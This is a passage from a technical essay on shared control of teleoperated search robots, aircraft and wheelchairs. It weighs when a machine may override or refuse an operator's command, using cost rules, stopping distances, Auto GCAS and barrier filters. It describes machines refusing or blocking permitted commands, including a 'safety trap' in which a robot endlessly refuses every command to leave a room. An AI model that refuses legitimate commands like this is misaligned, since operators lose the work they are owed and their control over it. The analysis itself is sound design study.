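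A robot can find out whether the operator would withdraw a command by resisting it and observing the response. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a robot arm that estimates how likely its user is to switch goals in response to its actions. It guides an adaptable user towards a better goal, and goes along with a stubborn one to keep that person's trust. The search robot could similarly stop once and show the operator the beam. If the operator backs away, the stop was welcome, but if the operator repeats the command with the beam on the screen, the robot can drive on.

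Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that whether a robot should give way to a repeated command depends on who or what is in danger. A user should be able to overrule a refusal that protects only the user, but not one that protects the surroundings, because bystanders have not agreed to the risk. If the refusal protects only the machine, the user should be able to overrule it in an emergency. On this view, the operator may sacrifice the robot's track to reach a survivor but may not drive over someone lying in the rubble. Anyone who overrules a refusal needs authorisation and takes on the liability. The paper leaves open who has the right to let the machine be damaged, which matters when a rescue service has borrowed the robot.

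The rule for bystanders is reasonable if the robot can recognise a bystander. If its software mistakes a moving curtain for a person, a refusal that nobody can overrule would keep the operator from reaching a survivor. A safer version would let a second person or a second sensor confirm that the way is clear.

### Warning or acting

If the robot has time to stop, it may also have time to warn, and a warning leaves the decision with the operator. Preferring a warning follows a legal tradition that includes the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

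Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability to argue that a machine sometimes has to take authority without being given it. In the example closest to the beam case, a driver is about to change lanes and has not noticed a faster car coming up from behind. The driver's car can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that changing lanes takes more force ("soft protection"), or block the lane change completely ("hard protection").

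The chance of preventing the accident depends on whether the computer detects the driver's action (*A*) and recognises that the situation is unsafe (*U*). They put the computer's judgement in quotation marks, so *P*("U"|U) is the probability that it judges an unsafe situation to be unsafe. For hard protection, the chance of preventing the accident is

*P*("A"|A) × *P*("U"|U).

For a warning, it is

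*P*("A"|A) × *P*("U"|U) × *P*(the driver breaks off | warning).

The last factor is at most 1, so a warning never prevents more accidents than a block. Soft protection has a similar extra factor, the chance that the driver gives in to the stiff wheel.

A car has to infer that its driver is about to change lanes from cues such as glances in the mirror. A teleoperated robot receives the command directly, so *P*("A"|A) is close to 1. If the robot detects 95 per cent of real hazards and its operator responds in time to 60 per cent of warnings, stopping the robot automatically would prevent 95 per cent of the collisions, while warning the operator would prevent 57 per cent.

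When the way is safe, all three responses occur equally often by mistake, but with different consequences: a false warning annoys the driver, a stiff wheel takes an extra push, and a block makes the driver miss a chance to change lanes. The formulas assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently and that a block always works once applied. Under these assumptions, they prove that acting prevents more accidents than warning. They don't prove that this benefit justifies the unneeded overrides, because they leave out the consequences of mistaken responses.

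*To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) explains why people fail to respond to correct warnings. They may have too little time, be distracted, or interpret the warning reasonably but wrongly. An operator who has had trouble with dusty sensors all week might well assume that dust set off the alarm at the beam.

People may dislike automatic action even when it is more effective than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai in which the computer never made a mistake. When drivers disregarded warnings, the warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action did. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but did not fully accept a system that blocked a lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have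 failed to do, but may resent one that prevents them from doing what they want. The operator may therefore resent a robot that stops at the beam. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection as a remedy, which for the search robot could mean a stop that the operator can cancel with a firm push on the stick.

Inagaki recommends support in layers. The system first helps the person perceive the situation, then warns them if their behaviour does not fit it, and acts only if the mismatch continues or little time is left. The time needed for a warning depends on speed, braking distance and latency. A ground robot has an advantage here because it can stop, which usually gives it time to ask the operator. A lack of time therefore justifies a short stop much more easily than a long takeover.

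### Overrides that make things worse

An override can itself do harm. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. A search robot that halts in a doorway may block the rescue workers following it, and one that steers away from the beam may drive into a hole its rangefinder does not cover.

Intervention can also improve on the operator's driving. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) presents a controller that blends the operator's joypad commands with those of an obstacle-avoidance program, and reports that it outperformed ordinary teleoperation in a simulated disaster-response task. Unlike a full takeover, blending lets the operator influence the robot's movement throughout.

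Even if each override is right on its own, a series of them can ruin a mission. Hornig and Mirsky show how this happens in the Intelligent Disobedience Game. At each turn, the leader proposes an action and the follower obeys or disobeys. An action can reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The leader recognises actions that reach the goal but cannot tell harmful actions from the rest, while the follower can tell all three kinds apart. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes again.

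The leader scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The follower scores +1 for refusing a harmful action and −1 for refusing a harmless one. With these scores, the follower's best strategy is to refuse harmful actions and carry out the others. If an action would reach the goal, the leader's best strategy is to propose it, and the follower obeys.

Overriding the operator can make a mission fail in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states from which no harmless action leads to the goal or out of the set. If the search robot enters a side room and a beam falls across the only exit, it can drive around the room safely but refuses every command to leave, so the mission fails even though the robot survives. The follower, here the robot, also gains a point each time it refuses a harmful action, so the scoring rewards it for staying in the trap. Hornig and Mirsky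 argue that if a safe route to the goal exists from the start, both sides will reach the goal if they play optimally. If there is no safe route, the refusals continue forever. An operator might then prefer to risk the beam, since only the robot could be lost.

The game assumes that the follower always knows which actions are harmful and that the world does not change, though Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes and real surroundings change. The leader also never mistakes a harmful action for one that reaches the goal, as a teleoperator might. The game therefore fits a guide dog's handler, who knows that there may be unseen cars, better than an operator who believes that the corridor is clear.

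In the version of the game for machine learning, the follower also loses a point if it obeys a harmful command. If the probability that a command was harmful were *p*, refusing would earn the follower 2*p* − 1 on average and obeying would earn −*p*, so it would score better by refusing whenever *p* was more than one third. This is a weakness in the scoring, because the threshold would be the same whether the hazard was a scratch or a death, and whether the mission was a training exercise or a rescue.

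### Weighing the costs

A better threshold depends on what is at stake. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *H* the harm it would do, *e* the chance that the override prevents that harm, and *D* the cost of the override itself. If the robot obeys, the expected loss is *pH*. If it overrides, the operator pays *D*, and the harm still occurs whenever the override fails, so the expected loss is *D* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*. Overriding is better when

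*p·e·H* > *D*,

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *D*/(*eH*).

The cost *D* includes lost time, missed opportunities and the operator's annoyance. It averages over real and phantom hazards because stopping for a curtain wastes the whole delay, while hitting a real beam would have delayed the robot anyway. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) includes a similar cost in its control software, penalising the robot for departing from the action the user's command would directly produce, because earlier studies suggested that users prefer to keep control.

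A robot with several ways to respond should choose the one with the largest value of *p·e·H* − *D*. Suppose that *H* is 10,000, that stopping works 90 per cent of the time and has a *D* of 500, and that slowing down works half the time and has a *D* of 100. If *p* is 0.5, the value is 4,000 for stopping and 2,400 for slowing down, so the robot should stop. If *p* is 0.08, the value is 220 for stopping and 300 for slowing down, so it should slow down.

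Urgency raises *D*, because a minute lost matters more when someone is bleeding. Suppose a survivor is calling from the next room and a second robot is ready to replace the first. *H* stays at 10,000, but *D* rises from 500 to 5,000. The threshold for stopping rises from 0.056 to 0.56, so a robot that is only 50 per cent sure of the hazard should obey. Without the second robot, urgency also raises *H*, since a jammed robot would leave the survivor without help. If *H* rises to 50,000, the threshold falls to 0.11 and the robot should stop. Urgency therefore favours obedience only when it raises *D* by a larger factor than *H*.

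The rule also applies to expendable robots. If a bomb-disposal team has spares and values the loss of one robot at 400, a stop that works 90 per cent of the time can save at most 360 on average. With *D* at 500, the robot should obey even if it is certain that the command will wreck it. If the same command could set off the bomb near people, *H* is far larger and the robot should stop.

These figures are only as reliable as the judgement behind them. No instrument can measure a survivor's life and a broken track in the same units, so the people responsible for the mission have to set *H* and *D*, ideally before it starts.

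### How sure the robot must be that the operator is aware

The operator's command is evidence about a suspected hazard only if the operator can see the spot. If an operator with a clear view drives straight on, there is probably nothing there.

In an illustrative case, the robot's sensor gives a 50 per cent chance that the hazard is real. An operator who is aware of what is at the spot drives at a real hazard 2 per cent of the time and at a phantom 90 per cent of the time. (The other 10 per cent covers turning off for unrelated reasons.) An unaware operator drives on 90 per cent of the time in both cases. If the operator is certainly aware and drives on, Bayes' rule gives

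*p* = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.02.

If the robot is certain that the operator is unaware, *p* stays at 0.5. For cases in between, let *q* be the robot's probability, before it takes the command into account, that the operator is aware. The chance that the operator drives at a real hazard is 0.02*q* + 0.90(1 − *q*), and the same calculation gives the values below. As before, *H* is 10,000, *D* is 500 and *e* is 0.9, so the robot should override if *p* is above about 0.056.

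| Probability that the operator is aware | *p* after the command | *p·e·H* | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 4,500 | Override |
| 50% | 0.34 | 3,040 | Override |
| 72% | 0.23 | 2,060 | Override |
| 90% | 0.11 | 960 | Override |
| 98% | 0.04 | 360 | Obey |
| 100% | 0.02 | 200 | Obey |

The robot should stop unless the probability that the operator has seen the spot is above about 96 per cent. The harm is 20 times as great as the loss from stopping, so a small chance that the operator is unaware can outweigh a large chance that the stop is unneeded.

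Gaze alone would be too unreliable a sign of awareness for the robot to obey the operator. Biswas and colleagues' results imply that when their network labelled an object as noticed, the driver had noticed it about 72 per cent of the time. Having the operator acknowledge a warning could provide enough further evidence. If aware operators confirmed 90 per cent of warnings and unaware ones confirmed 5 per cent by habit, a confirmation would raise the probability of awareness from 72 to about 98 per cent, and the robot should obey. If unaware operators confirmed 20 per cent by habit, the probability would rise only to 92 per cent, and the robot should still stop.

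The calculation gives the wrong answer when an operator knowingly accepts damage to reach a survivor. It treats awareness only as evidence of whether the hazard is real, and assumes that aware operators almost never drive at real hazards. In a rescue, they might do so 30 per cent of the time. For an operator who is certainly aware, *p* would then be 0.25 and *p·e·H* would be 2,250, so the rule would make the robot override someone who was knowingly taking the risk. The error is in *D*, which was set for a routine mission. An informed operator who drives on has judged that the delay would do more harm than the damage. Unless other people are in danger, the robot should accept that judgement and raise *D* to match.

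## When the robot must act

A stop prevents a collision only if the robot still has room to brake. The chance that an override prevents the harm, *e* in the cost rule, drops towards zero as the robot nears the hazard. The robot therefore needs an activation condition, a rule that decides when its override authority begins. The simplest one compares the robot's distance to the hazard with its stopping distance.

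### The latest moment for a stop

Until the brakes take hold, the robot keeps moving at its full speed *v* for a reaction time *t*. It then slows at a deceleration *a*, which takes a further *v*²/(2*a*). Adding a margin *m* for errors gives the stopping distance:

*s* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *m*.

Suppose a robot drives at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.1 m. If its own software reacts in 0.1 seconds, it needs 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7 m to stop. If a remote operator has to stop it, and latency and human reaction together take 1.5 seconds, it needs 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 2.1 m.

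When the robot is more than 2.1 m from the obstacle, a warning can be enough, because an operator who responds promptly can still stop the robot. Between 2.1 m and 0.7 m, only the robot can prevent the collision. Between 0.7 m and 0.6 m, the robot can still avoid the obstacle, but it stops within the safety margin. Closer than 0.6 m, it hits the obstacle even with its brakes fully on, though braking reduces the impact.

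The warning window is the time between the detection of a hazard and the last moment when a warning can help. If the sensors detect the obstacle at 3 m, the window lasts 0.9 seconds. If they detect it at 2 m, there is no window. The 1.5 seconds allowed for the operator to respond should be based on a slow operator, since half of all operators are slower than the median. An operator who takes a second longer needs a warning at 3.1 m, so a warning at 3 m comes too late.

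| Speed | Distance needed by the robot's software | Distance needed by a remote operator | Stretch where only the robot can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.51 m | 0.35 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.28 m | 0.98 m | 0.70 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.70 m | 2.10 m | 1.40 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.30 m | 5.10 m | 2.80 m |

The search robot is driving at 0.5 m/s when it detects the fallen beam half a metre ahead. Its operator would need almost a metre to stop it, so a warning alone would come too late. The software can stop it in 0.28 m, so it could wait a little under half a second before braking. Lunokhod-1's crew took about 5 seconds to respond, during which the rover travelled only 1.4 m at its usual 1 km/h. At 10 km/h it would have travelled 14 m before braking began.

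The formula must use a deceleration the robot can achieve on the ground it is crossing. If dust or a downhill slope halves that deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the software needs 1.2 m to stop the robot instead of 0.7 m.

Engineers also use time to collision, which is the distance to the hazard divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The search robot is one second from the beam. The measure is convenient for moving hazards because it accounts for both speeds. If a robot and a pedestrian 2 m apart approach each other at 1 m/s each, the gap closes at 2 m/s and they will meet in one second. In the time the robot takes to react and stop, it travels 0.6 m and the pedestrian 1.1 m, so with the 0.1 m margin it has to start reacting when they are 1.8 m apart.

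A fixed time to collision is a poor activation condition, however, because it doesn't account for braking. With the figures in the table, the robot must trigger a stop at least 0.55 seconds before the collision at 0.5 m/s, 0.7 seconds at 1 m/s, and 1.15 seconds at 2 m/s. A threshold of 0.7 seconds would be slightly early at 0.5 m/s and much too late at 2 m/s.

### Sensor range sets a speed limit

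A robot cannot brake for something it has not detected. If its sensor reaches a distance *R*, the stopping distance has to fit inside *R*, and solving the formula for speed gives the highest safe value:

*v*<sub>max</sub> = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*a*(*R* − *m*)) − *a·t*.

With a sensor range of 0.5 m and the same figures as before, the speed limit is 0.8 m/s if the robot stops itself. If it relied on its operator to stop it, the limit would be 0.25 m/s. An onboard stop therefore lets the robot drive about three times as fast with the same sensor.

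How often the sensor takes readings also matters. At four scans a second, as on the Carnegie Mellon lunar rover, up to a quarter of a second can pass before the laser registers a new obstacle. Adding that delay to a 0.1-second reaction time lowers the speed limit at a range of 1 m from 1.2 to 1.0 m/s with the same brakes.

A sensor's usable range is the distance at which it reliably detects a given hazard, which can be far shorter than the range on its data sheet. A lidar that detects a wall at 30 m may detect a dangling cable only at 1 m, so where such cables may be present, the usable range is 1 m. At a blind corner, the usable range shrinks to the distance to the corner. If the software does not slow the robot there, the robot may detect a beam beyond the corner as promptly as it was designed to and still hit it.

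### Acting early or late

The stopping distance gives the latest moment to act, but a robot can act earlier. Acting early allows gentle braking, tolerates measurement errors, and leaves the operator time to object. However, the robot will also override many operators who were about to turn anyway. Suppose nine out of ten operators who drive to within 2.1 m of an obstacle have seen it and turn away before coming within 1 m. A robot that stops all ten at 2.1 m makes nine unneeded overrides for each useful one, whereas waiting until 0.7 m avoids those nine because the operators have already turned.

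Late activation requires accurate estimates. If the robot in this example starts to brake at 0.7 m but decelerates at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², a 20 per cent shortfall, it travels 0.1 + 0.625 = 0.725 m, which exceeds the whole margin, and hits the obstacle. Designers can combine the two approaches by slowing the robot early and stopping it late, much as guarded motion did on the Idaho robots.

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation for the US aviation regulator, shows how often early activation can get in the way. It tested NASA software for light aircraft that commands a climb or a climbing turn when a plane is about to fly into the ground. The software prevented the crash in 98.45 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains, when the plane was near the lowest speed at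 which it can fly.

The same software did much worse on ordinary flights. Hook and colleagues ran it on recorded tracks of more than 8,000 flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys airport in Los Angeles, and 34.05 per cent of the flights would have had at least one unnecessary activation. The great majority of these activations were near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose. Practice landings and training for emergency landings caused many of them, even though the software suppresses activations near runways. Early activation also seemed to be a cause, since the planes in the simulations usually still had a comfortable gap above the terrain.

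The 34 per cent only approximates what pilots would experience. The recordings held only position, altitude and ground speed, so the team had to reconstruct each plane's bank and pitch, and it traced at least one false activation to the recorded elevation. The result is still a warning for designers of ground robots, because landing a plane and pushing open a door with the search robot are both planned contacts that resemble accidents until the last moment.

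### Fighter aircraft that pull up at the last instant

The most developed example of late activation is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on US fighter aircraft. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or become disoriented in cloud, and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

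The software uses the aircraft's position, speed and performance to repeatedly predict the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape now. On the F-16, the escape is a roll to wings-level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The software compares the predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the software scans the terrain around both the aircraft's current and projected positions. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path is about to touch the ground, and then the software flies the escape.

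This is the stopping-distance calculation with a pull-up in place of braking. A jet diving at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees loses roughly 140 m of height while a 5 g pull levels it out. If it must first roll upright, it loses another 100 m for each second of rolling. An upright jet can therefore start its recovery later than an upside-down one at the same height and speed.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, give the designers' three priorities in order:

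1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collision with the ground.

Preventing crashes ranks last among the priorities of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. A paper by its engineers, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise puts avoiding nuisance above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and it saves nobody while it is off. Earlier systems relied mainly on warnings, which produced false alarms and were useless to an unconscious pilot.

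To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain in varied conditions and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The developers measured nuisance by time, whereas previous efforts had used height above the ground. They set a point after which pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. The nuisance budget is the interval from that point to the last moment when the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground, and the system has to act within it.

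Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the recovery approaches, so it does not surprise the pilot. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued the arrowheads and a recovery that resembled their training. Lyons and colleagues caution that some pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than they otherwise would.

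Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighters, reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. One of the pilots was a student who had passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was recovering.

The number of F-22 saves is disputed. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) reports three activations between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin considers only one definite. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a June 2020 case in which a pilot became disoriented in weather that required flying by instruments. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* uses the Safety Center's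 count and gives a total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. As the F-22 has one seat, that makes 15 aircraft and 16 pilots, or 13 aircraft and 14 pilots by Lockheed Martin's stricter count. Either total may have grown since. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can know whether a conscious pilot would have pulled up in time.

The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reported upgrades to the F-16 version of the system. The Navy will begin fitting the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

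All these pilots are on board, so their record is limited evidence about remote operation. A pilot feels the aircraft roll and pull, and can cancel the manoeuvre at once. A remote operator learns of an override only through the link. At 1 m/s, a last-moment stop takes 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill, but an operator's objection takes 1.5 seconds to reach the robot, so the stop is over before the operator can cancel it. This matters little for a stop, because the operator can simply drive on, but it is a strong reason not to give a remote robot a last-moment manoeuvre that nobody can undo.

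The hazard is different as well. Mountains do not move, so a jet can rely on a terrain map. A fallen beam is not on any map, so the search robot depends on short-range sensors. Unlike a jet, though, it can stop. The nuisance budget could also apply to the robot, provided that designers measure it with operators who work through the real cameras, screens and delays. An operator who misjudges distance on a flat picture may reach the limit of comfort much earlier or later than someone sitting in the vehicle.

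### Control barrier functions

An activation condition based on stopping distance works like a switch: the operator has full control until the robot brakes. A safety filter works more gradually. It is software that passes safe commands unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible. Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a measure of safety written *h* that has to stay at or above zero. For a robot approaching a beam, *h* can be the distance to the beam minus the smallest distance the designers allow:

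*h* = *d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>.

Forbidding negative values of *h* would not be enough, because a robot could arrive at the limit at full speed. The filter therefore also limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α·h*,

where *α* is a positive number that the designers choose. The smaller *h* is, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A robot that starts with *h* above zero and always obeys this condition never gets below zero, because *h* can shrink no faster than an exponential decay, which approaches zero without crossing it.

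Many commands may satisfy the condition, so the filter solves a small optimisation problem many times a second. It looks for the command *u* that minimises

‖*u* − *u*<sub>operator</sub>‖²

among all those that satisfy the condition and lie within the machine's own limits. If the operator's command is already safe, the difference is zero and the command goes through untouched. Otherwise the robot receives the permitted command nearest to it.

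If the robot drives straight at the beam with speed *v*, the distance *d* falls at the rate *v*, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v*. The condition then becomes

*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>).

With *α* = 1 per second, *d* = 1.0 m and *d*<sub>min</sub> = 0.3 m, the highest permitted speed is 0.7 m/s. If the operator commands 1.0 m/s, the robot drives at 0.7 m/s. The table shows what happens to the same command as the robot gets closer.

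| Distance to the beam | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.2 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.7 m/s | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

Such a filter takes over gradually. The override begins just inside 1.3 m with a tiny reduction in speed and grows until the robot stops. If the operator commands only 0.5 m/s, it begins at 0.8 m. The operator may not notice the first corrections, so the screen should show, well before the robot stops, that the filter is active.

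When a robot can move in more than one dimension, the filter can leave part of a command unchanged. Suppose a robot whose wheels let it move in any direction receives a command to go forward at 1.0 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s, with a flat wall 1.0 m ahead. The filter cuts the forward speed to 0.7 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 0.3 m/s. The robot approaches the wall and ends up moving along it at the minimum distance.

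The choice of *α* determines how early the filter acts. With *α* = 5 per second, a command of 1.0 m/s would pass unchanged until the robot was 0.5 m from the beam. To follow the speed limit from there, the robot would have to slow at a rate of *α·v*, which is 5 m/s² at first, but its brakes can manage only 1 m/s². The highest suitable value for this robot at this speed is therefore *α* = 1, which requires just 1 m/s². With that value, the filter starts to slow the robot at 1.3 m, although a full stop with the same 0.3 m margin could begin as late as 0.9 m. Designers can make the filter act later without exceeding the brakes' limit by building the braking distance into *h*.

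A filter of this kind uses only geometry. It responds the same way whether or not the operator has seen the beam, and it stops the robot 0.3 m short of the curtain, just as it would for a wall, unless someone removes the curtain from its list of obstacles.

### Why the limit has to be strict and come last

Other software keeps robots away from obstacles by penalizing closeness to them, and weighs this penalty against other goals, such as following the operator's hand. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* that the other goals can outweigh the penalty. In a narrow passage, the software may let the robot briefly come too close to an obstacle in order to follow the operator more closely. A barrier condition is a strict limit that the software may not break for better tracking.

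Some robots blend the operator's command with one from an autonomous program, and a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the operator steers left around a post and the program steers right, averaging the commands sends the robot into the post. Guler and colleagues therefore apply the barrier after the blending, when the software calculates the angles of a robot arm's joints.

Their guarantee is only approximate in practice. The solver satisfies the limits to within a small numerical tolerance, and it relies on the arm moving only a little at each step. In simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, the barrier reduced the time the arm spent inside the safety margin and increased its clearance.

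### Moving hazards and wrong measurements

The speed limit of 0.7 m/s holds only if the obstacle stays still. If a person walks towards the robot at speed *w*, the gap closes at *v* + *w*, and the condition becomes

*v* ≤ *α*(*d* − *d*<sub>min</sub>) − *w*.

When a person 1.0 m away approaches at 0.5 m/s, the robot may drive toward them at no more than 0.2 m/s. If the person approaches at 1.0 m/s, the limit is −0.3 m/s, so the robot has to back away. If there is a wall behind it, there may be no permitted command. Software that treats the person approaching at 1.0 m/s as a fixed obstacle allows the robot to drive at 0.7 m/s, so the gap can close at 1.7 m/s.

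Measurement errors weaken the protection. If the rangefinder overstates every distance by 0.2 m, a robot that should halt 0.3 m from the beam halts at 0.1 m. If it overstates them by 0.4 m, the robot hits the beam while the calculated *h* is still positive. The minimum distance must therefore cover the sensor's error, any lag between the command and the motion, and the space the designers want to keep free.

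### Getting stuck in clutter

A barrier filter picks the best command for the next instant and does not plan a route. If the operator steers straight at the middle of a wide obstacle, the nearest permitted command is eventually to stand still. The robot is then safe but will not find the way around by itself. With rubble on three sides, the filter may reduce every forward command to zero, and the operator has to back out.

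Clutter also makes the calculation harder. Each obstacle adds a condition, and there may be no command within the limits of the motors and brakes that satisfies them all. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, note that designers often deal with this by letting the solver relax a condition for a penalty, which gives up the strict guarantee of safety. The space around obstacles is also non-convex, so a straight line between two safe points can pass through an unsafe one. Many barrier methods do not handle such spaces directly.

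Chaubey and colleagues replace the barrier with a set of safe states that they calculate in advance. A state combines position and speed, and it belongs to the set only if some permitted command will keep the robot in the set at the next step despite any disturbance within known bounds. For example, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² is safe 0.4 m from a wall at 0.5 m/s, because it needs 0.125 m to stop, but not at 1 m/s, because it then needs 0.5 m. At each step, the controller selects the command closest to the operator's that keeps the robot in the set, so it always has a safe command available at the next step.

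The software handles non-convex space by describing each obstacle in terms of its sides. A robot avoids a rectangular block by staying to the left or right of it, or in front of or behind it. The solver chooses the command and a side for each obstacle together, and it can change sides as the operator steers. It averaged 1.81 milliseconds per step in a simulated maze with five blocks. In the worst case, though, the time grows exponentially with the number of sides, which would be a concern in a heap of rubble.

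A user guided a 19 mm peg through 32 mm wide passages with a real robot arm, under position disturbances of up to 3 mm. The controller kept the peg off the walls and corrected the user only where necessary. Chaubey and colleagues note that the method also suits teleoperation over a delayed link if the software runs on the robot, because it then remains safe whatever command arrives.

The method assumes that the designers know how the robot responds to commands and that this response is linear, so doubling a command doubles its effect. The response is not linear when the robot's tracks slip on broken plaster. The controller still minimises only the immediate change to the operator's command. It guarantees that the robot always has a safe next move, which may be to stay where it is, but it does not guarantee that the robot will reach the next room.

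### A humanoid robot at the electrical switches

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a barrier filter on a task where the robot must touch one object and avoid an identical one next to it. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a Unitree G1 humanoid, which had a rigid tool on its right wrist. Two unpowered switches hung side by side on a wall, and the operator selected one as the target before each trial.

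The robot's head camera measured the scene once, and software represented it as a set of boxes. The software removed the target switch from the list of obstacles, so the tool could reach it, and kept the other switch and two areas of wall. About 50 times a second, the filter calculated the distance from each corner of the tool to each box. It kept every corner at least 5 cm from the boxes and let the gap beyond that limit shrink by at most 35 per cent per step. If the operator kept pushing towards the wrong switch after the tool reached the 5 cm limit, the arm went back to its starting position and waited for a new instruction to resume.

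The operator completed 10 of 12 target operations. Both failures came when the operator changed the target to the other switch, which the tool could not properly reach from where the robot stood. In all 12 rounds, the operator deliberately moved the tool towards the wrong switch, but it never made contact. In 11 of them, this made the arm return automatically at least once. The measured distance to the wrong switch never fell below 49.04 mm, so the lag between command and motion used up less than 1 mm of the margin.

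In the remaining round, the arm froze for 61 seconds. The tool had moved past the edge of the box around the wrong switch, into a position where the software could not calculate its usual limits. The software therefore held the arm still, which kept it in that position until the operator requested a return. Freezing was safe beside a dead switch, but a robot that froze in a burning building could be lost. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the hold needs a time limit or an automatic way out.

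The trial also shows that the amount of override can vary. The filter altered 8.45 per cent of the eligible commands when the robot stood in one position and 26.78 per cent in another. Liu and colleagues suggest that this was because the tool started 28 cm from the wrong switch in the first position and only 12 cm from it in the second. The same operator doing the same job could therefore barely notice the filter or find it intervening often, depending on where the robot stood.

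In a separate simulation, the robot used one finger to press a button that had other buttons nearby. It completed 5 of 9 runs without forbidden contact when it had no filter, and all 9 with the complete filter. When the filter allowed any part of the robot to touch the target, instead of just the fingertip, the number fell to 6 because another finger pressed against the guard around the button. Permission for contact works better when it covers only what the task requires. The physical robot had only the broader permission, which covered the whole target switch.

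Liu and colleagues also gave the simulated filter an outdated map. The robot still pressed the button when they moved the panel 30 mm sideways, but when they turned the panel by 5 degrees, it went through all the motions without pressing the button. It touched nothing it should not have, so the mission failed without damaging the equipment. This is only partly reassuring, because they tried just two small changes and every obstacle was still roughly where the map showed it. The filter on the physical robot would not have registered a new obstacle either, because its boxes were fixed once the trial began. If someone had leaned a metal ladder against the wall after the camera took its measurements, the filter would not have stopped the tool from hitting it.

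## Sharing control during an override and handing it back

Designers must also decide how much the robot may do once the activation condition gives it override authority. Allowing it only to stop can leave the operator unable to continue, but if it is allowed to steer, it can take a route the operator did not choose.

### A monitor that can only stop

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, present a design for a wheelchair that an operator drives over the internet for the occupant. Its onboard software has very little authority. A safety monitor reads a laser scanner, and if an obstacle comes within 50 cm in the direction of travel, the monitor may halt the chair, apply the brake and alert the operator. It may never start, restart or steer the chair.

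The scanner measures a single horizontal slice, so it misses drops below that slice and overhangs above it. A monitor that steered around a table leg could therefore steer the occupant down a flight of stairs, whereas a mistaken stop usually only causes a delay.

Four sources of control act on the chair, in a fixed order:

| Rank | Source | What it can do | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
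| 1 | Emergency button, within reach of the occupant or an attendant | Stops the chair until someone physically releases the button | It bypasses the main computer, the link and the operator's screen, so it still works if they fail |
| 2 | Safety monitor | Stops the chair | It runs on board, so it does not need the link, and it cannot cause movement |
| 3 | Occupant's joystick | Drives the chair, and blocks remote commands at once and for a set time afterwards | The occupant is on the spot and bears the risk, so the remote operator may never overrule the occupant |
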